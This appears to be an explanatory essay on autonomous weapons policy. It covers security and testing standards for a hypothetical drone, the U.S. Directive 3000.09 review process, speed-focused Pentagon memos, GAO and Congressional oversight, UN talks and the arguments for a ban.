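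The demand cannot be met literally against adversaries, because a strong enough jammer can degrade any drone that relies on radio. A usable standard has to specify how much interference a weapon must withstand and what it should do when the interference is stronger. The White House gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to prepare baseline security practices and standard testing methods for review.

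### What a security standard would require

A standard for the example drone could ask for five things.

| Requirement | What the army must be able to show | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signed software | The drone runs only code and models that the army has approved | A hidden trigger in an approved version |
| Recorded data origins | Where each training picture came from, and who labelled or changed it | Scenes the enemy staged |
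| Tamper resistance | A drone that someone opens erases its keys and model | An enemy with many captured drones and plenty of time |
| Independent attack testing | A skilled outside team has tried to cause unintended engagements | Tricks the team didn't think of |
| Plan for compromised units | Staff can cancel keys and ground the fleet within a set time | Drones already in the air without a link |

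The SolarWinds attack shows why the supplier's signature isn't enough. The army should test each update and then add its own signature, and the drone should install only software that has both. The army would then also control when updates are installed, which would address much of the worry about suppliers without anyone having to judge their motives.

Attack testing needs a different kind of pass mark from ordinary trials. If a team tries to fool the drone 299 times and fails every time, the formula for trials without failures doesn't show that an enemy would succeed less than 1% of the time, because the team's attempts aren't a random sample of what an enemy might try. A report should instead describe the effort behind the result, for example that six specialists worked for three months with two captured drones and caused no unintended engagements. Armies would have to repeat the exercise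 as attackers learn, and give the team enough freedom to find and report flaws that embarrass the manufacturer.

The plan for compromised units needs a time limit that the army has tested in drills. If an army launching 200 drones an hour takes six hours to discover a corrupted update and stop the launches, it will have launched 1,200 drones with that update, compared with 200 if it takes one hour.

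## The rules a weapon must satisfy before deployment

Once engineers have tested and secured the example drone, somebody has to decide whether an army may use it. In the United States, that decision depends largely on Directive 3000.09, which is overdue for revision.

In NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump told the Defense Department to update the Directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The Directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before then, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out. The deadline for the update passed on 3 September. By early December there was no public text of an update and no reliable report that the Department had issued one, though it may have finished one without publishing it.

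The memorandum suggests what a new version would have to cover. It says the AI that national security agencies adopt must be designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but its definitions of these terms include no figures. "Robustness" includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions, which is difficult for an image classifier. "Controllability" means being able to monitor a system and its results and to correct it as needed. A drone with no radio link doesn't fit that definition once it is in the air, so the new version would have to either rule out such drones or explain why limits set before launch count as control.

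Until a new text appears, the best guide to the rules is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023).

### Which weapons need a senior review

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Four groups of weapons are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
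- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people on board against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at objects
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as jammers

A ship's Phalanx gun is exempt when it fires at missiles under a sailor's supervision. The example drone is not exempt because it searches for targets unsupervised.

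The first exemption depends on what the Department intends. If the maker of the example drone sold it as a weapon whose operator picks every target, it would need no senior review, even if its software could choose targets. A commander who later wanted to let it choose would first need the approval that the programme had skipped. The military service that wants the weapon first judges whether it needs a review, and must document any decision that the weapon is exempt. A working group of officials from across the Department can advise on request.

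Exempt weapons still have to go through testing, safety work and legal review.

### What each step demands

| Step | Who decides | Evidence about reliability | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before development | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | A design that limits failures, and plans for testing | None |
| Testing | The service's testers, with the operational test office overseeing major programmes | Results in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts | None in the Directive, though a programme can set its own |
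| Safety acceptance | An official whose rank depends on the risk | Estimates of how likely and how severe accidents would be | Bands of probability, but no pass mark |
| Legal review | Lawyers for the service and the Department | What the weapon does and how forces will use it | None |
| Review before fielding | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Test results, trained operators and a monitoring plan | None |

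At the first review, the drone exists mainly as a design, so the officials judge what it is supposed to do. They check that it will stay within the time and area its commander intends, that its way of choosing targets accounts for the risk to anything that isn't a target, and that the test plans are good enough given the harm an unintended engagement could do. It is sensible to require more evidence when the possible harm is greater. A drone meant for farmland with villages needs more proof than one meant for empty desert, but the officials decide how much is enough.

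By the second review, the officials should have results. Suppose the drone has completed 299 varied sorties without an unintended engagement, which supports a rate below 1% per sortie. Under the Directive, the officials could accept that rate or ask for 0.1%, which would take nearly 3,000 such sorties.

The U.S. Department of Defense recognised this gap in 2023. It made the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing research priorities that include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, but the Directive itself contains no such thresholds. The under secretary must also oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for every part of a weapon that isn't AI. For the AI, the task is to turn the Department's ethical principles into testable requirements, which is much harder. One of those principles is that AI should be reliable within well-defined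 uses, but a tester can't fail a classifier for being unreliable without first deciding how many errors are too many.

Before fielding, engineers must also show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, such as a drone attacking tractors. Each correction requires more tests, but a new senior review is necessary only if a change to the algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures is substantial enough to fall outside the earlier approval. An army could probably retrain its classifier every month under one approval, but an approval to attack tanks in open country shouldn't cover attacks on supply lorries in towns.

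Safety acceptance is the only step with standard probability figures, which come from the risk table in MIL-STD-882E. Even a High risk can be accepted by a senior enough official.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive both reviews by the three senior officials if there is an urgent military need. The waiver clause doesn't mention the separate rules on testing and legal review, the work those officials would have judged, so those rules should still apply, at least on paper.

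Outsiders can't tell how strictly officials apply these rules. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Without a list of approvals and refusals, outsiders can't know whether the reviews have ever stopped a weapon because it made too many mistakes.

### Legal review in America and Britain

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires its parties to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the treaty, but the Defense Department has its own policy of reviewing weapons. A department directive requires lawyers to complete a preliminary review before formal development and another review before fielding, and it also requires legal review of modifications.

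The main rules are that a weapon must not be banned by treaty, cause unnecessary suffering or be indiscriminate by nature. Reliability matters mostly to the last rule, which prohibits weapons that their users can't direct at a specific military target. A drone that attacked vehicles at random would clearly violate it, but the law doesn't specify the error rate at which a poor classifier makes a weapon indiscriminate.

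Reviewers also consider the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. The example drone could pass because an army can lawfully use it against tanks in an evacuated area, but that wouldn't make it lawful to launch the drone over a road full of refugees. The commander has to judge whether each attack is lawful, and needs to know the drone's error rate in those surroundings to judge well. A legal review is therefore most useful if the reviewers record the conditions on which they based their approval and share them with the people who will launch the drone.

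Few countries are publicly known to have formal review procedures, even among the parties to the treaty. Britain has them, and in 2024 its defence ministry also published JSP 936, a rulebook on dependable AI. JSP 936 covers military AI from office software to weapons, and makes named people responsible for a system's risks throughout its life. The American Directive is more specific about weapons, with its two reviews and list of exemptions. British policy is stricter on one point of principle, because it opposes weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement suited to the context. Neither country sets a single maximum error rate for all such weapons.

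### The case for speed

The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reported that Hegseth argued in September 2026 that the military's procedures can't keep up with the pace of war. It also gives an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. If an enemy changes its camouflage every few weeks, a year-long approval process may certify a weapon for conditions that no longer exist. While waiting for approval, soldiers may also have to use artillery that is worse for civilians.

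Hegseth had already made speed a priority in his AI strategy of 9 January. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, quote its message to officials that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Moving too slowly may well be the greater risk for software that drafts supply orders, but the comparison ought to be made for each weapon, not settled in advance for every use of AI.

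The April 2026 revision of American targeting doctrine gives another reason for hurry. It says that fast-moving wars and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". According to the Bloomberg report on NDTV, the doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI but doesn't supply them. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is wrong if it means a person picks each target, because American policy does not prohibit weapons that choose their own, as the Congressional Research Service stresses.

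Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September on defences against drones requires officials to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Anyone who rejects a request has to sign an explanation. If an official doesn't act within 30 days, whoever made the request must notify Hegseth's office. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of getting the information they need. When tests indicate a low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim approvals while the longer paperwork continues.

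Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected version of the guidance, dated 5 November, requires officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". It also drops a sentence about coordinating a fielding review with one of the Department's deputy general counsels. Pentagon spokespeople did not immediately explain the change.

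People may die while a weapon is delayed, and officials should count those deaths. Suppose drone attacks kill three people a month at bases that lack a new defensive gun, and the gun would stop every attack. Twelve people would die during four more months of testing. Suppose also that the gun may have a hidden fault that would kill 50 people, and that the extra tests would have a four-in-five chance of finding the fault in time to fix it. If the chance of a fault is *p*, fielding the gun now would lead to 50*p* deaths on average, while waiting would lead to 12 + 10*p*.

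| Chance of a hidden fault | Average deaths if fielded now | Average deaths after four more months of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 13 |
| 30% | 15 | 15 |
| 50% | 25 | 17 |

Fielding the gun now is safer if the chance of a fault, *p*, is below 30%. Hegseth's procedure makes officials record the 12 deaths, which they might otherwise ignore, but it doesn't help them estimate *p*. An official who has to justify every refusal in writing may also be tempted to assume *p* is small.

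The calculation suits defensive weapons best, since many of the people a fault would endanger are the people they protect. With the example drone, an early launch might save the army's own soldiers while the drone's mistakes killed foreign civilians. Under Simpson and Müller's conditions, an army couldn't justify that launch by combining both groups into a single total of lives saved and lost.

Interim approvals are a good idea if they also limit how many weapons are deployed, because a fault would then appear at one base instead of 50. Sharing safety reviews makes sense too. According to the official announcement in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the services will not repeat a review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials would need to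 treat new surroundings as such a change, because a gun that is safe at a desert base may not be safe beside an airport.

The memorandum covers only counter-drone defences, many of which are already exempt from the Directive's senior reviews. It doesn't shorten the approval of a drone that hunts tanks. If Hegseth extended the same terms to offensive weapons, officials would face the same pressure to approve them, and foreign civilians would bear more of the risk.

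### Testing in competitions and combat

Hegseth announced Project Agincourt on 30 September. Its main task is to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, that would spread autonomous and robotic weapons through the armed forces. A memorandum of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January for choosing the commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Army wants to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires" and other systems by the 2028 financial year.

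The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, promise in a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which weapons the military buys in quantity, and that no system "will be declared ready on paper". This could be a real improvement on buying weapons based on sales material. Whether it makes them safer depends on how performance is scored. A competition that rewards hits would favour a drone with a low firing threshold unless it also penalised attacks on civilian targets such as buses. Combat would provide the most realistic evidence, but it would put civilians at risk.

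The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which is best placed to insist on counting mistakes, has been shrinking. It checks for the Department and Congress whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth cut it to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size, saying much of its work was redundant. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The services would still do their own testing, but their testers belong to the organisations that want the weapons, and a smaller independent office can check less of their work.

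### Ten projects under review

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and published the results on 14 October 2026. The ten included software to identify targets, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions. The standard for these projects was six "responsible AI" tenets in a 2021 Pentagon memorandum. The tenets cover areas including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring.

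KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that most of the officials had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in an operational environment, which is partly reassuring, since teams ought to look for risks. It is more worrying that four said their requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.

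Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said that some projects were at an early stage and that the tenets were not binding rules. But the Directive requires any weapon that needs senior review to have a monitoring regime in place before it is fielded. If one of the three uncertain officials was working on such a weapon, someone would have to resolve that uncertainty before the second review.

Ten projects out of more than 300 can't show how common these problems are, but the GAO's finding about staff applies to the whole Department. The division that helps manage education on the guidelines had permission in 2023 to hire ten people, but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. The GAO thought the Department was unlikely to fill the rest. It recommended that the Department deal with the understaffing and define more clearly the duties and meeting schedules of the office that oversees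 its AI rules, and the Department agreed.

### What Congress requires and may add

U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the Department to tell Congress's defence committees about any waiver of the Directive within 30 days of issuing it. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and state how long it should last. The main text must be unclassified, but it can have a classified annex. The requirement doesn't let Congress block a waiver, and the Department could use many drones before the notice is due. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committees must also receive a report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

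The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in June 2026, in its draft of the 2027 defence bill. Liang describes a text that would write the Directive's review process into law and require weapons to have:

- supervision by human operators
- a way to intervene or end an attack
- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- enough data for controllers to monitor the weapon
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

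The example drone without a radio link might fail the first four requirements. A version with a link would meet them until somebody jammed the link. The final wording would therefore have to make clear whether a weapon needs these features only in its design or throughout its mission. The Senate committee also endorses wider use of lethal autonomous weapons in its text, so it probably didn't mean to ban every weapon that works without a link.

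According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the bill would in effect forbid autonomous lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The Directive already requires appropriate levels of human judgement. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term", with no fixed level of judgement for every situation.

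The most useful proposal for measuring reliability may be a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Testers could learn from mistakes that hurt nobody, and if the Department also recorded sorties and attacks, it could calculate error rates in use. The Senate text would also make the shrinking operational test office responsible for ensuring that these weapons work as anticipated against an enemy that adapts. A separate section would create a robotics command with its own operational test authority. That command would know its weapons well but would also have a stake in their passing the tests.

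The House passed its version of the bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The version its armed services committee approved in June told the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updated the Directive, but left it more discretion. Negotiators were still merging the two bills in early December, so the autonomous-weapons provisions were not yet law. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reported that the final package might appear within days.

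Support in Congress for Hegseth's new command looked tenuous, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. West and Strasiser had written that Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress didn't act.

### Testing and predictability at the United Nations

Governments at the UN talks have agreed on general principles more easily than on binding rules. In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles, including one that risk assessment should be part of designing, testing and deploying new weapons technology. In 2023 they agreed that states must not use an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. They also listed ways to control autonomous weapons, including limits on target types and on how long and where the weapons operate.

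In its paper for the 2026 talks, the ICRC asked for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Even if the example drone had a low average error rate, the army would need to know which conditions cause its errors, so that a commander could tell before launch whether the drone was likely to meet those conditions. A drone that made one inexplicable mistake in 10,000 attacks might be safer than one that made ten well-understood mistakes, but the second could be more likely to pass the ICRC's test.

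The United States has preferred voluntary commitments. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed its 2023 political declaration on military AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. The declaration calls for rigorous testing across a system's life, but endorsing states don't have to show anyone their test results. A treaty could require them to, but the UN talks work by consensus, so a single country can block one. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a treaty by 2026, but the talks are continuing without one.

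### The case for a ban

About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Better engineering could in principle address their objections about errors, but they also have objections that would apply even to a weapon that never hit the wrong target.

One of these is about dignity. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that even in war, a person who kills an enemy must have some minimal relationship with that enemy as a human being. A classifier that matches a shape to a profile has no such relationship. On this view, a drone wrongs the soldier it kills even if trials show that it is perfectly accurate.

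An artillery shell doesn't recognise its victims any more than an autonomous weapon does. Supporters of a ban can answer that a person aimed the shell, but a person also launched the drone after choosing the area, the hours and the type of target. The disagreement is about whether deciding to attack a category of people or objects counts as deciding to attack each one. If it doesn't, much long-range warfare may be wrong too. The objection about not recognising victims is also much weaker for a weapon that attacks only missiles or empty vehicles, which is one reason the ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people but only restrict the others.

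Another objection is that nobody would be responsible for a wrongful killing. The programmer didn't order it, the commander couldn't have foreseen it, and a machine can't be punished. Testing makes the problem worse in one respect, because a commander who relied on excellent results has a good excuse. Governments can reduce the problem by making officials answer for the decision to field a weapon. The American reviews at least identify who approved it, though that is much less useful to a victim's family when the approval is secret.

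The American government's strongest argument against a ban, made in a 2018 paper, is that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. If armies could show this for a particular weapon, banning it would mean accepting some deaths that the weapon would have prevented. Some supporters of a ban would accept those deaths on principle. Others expect cheap autonomous weapons to make attacks so frequent that total deaths would rise, a prediction that no trial of a single weapon can test.

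A ban would also be hard to enforce, because a permitted semi-autonomous drone may differ from a banned autonomous one by a single software setting. Inspectors can count missiles, but to check that setting they would need access to the code and every later update, which armies rarely show to foreigners. A treaty that allowed only weapons with error rates below some limit would be no easier to check, because inspectors would also need the test records.
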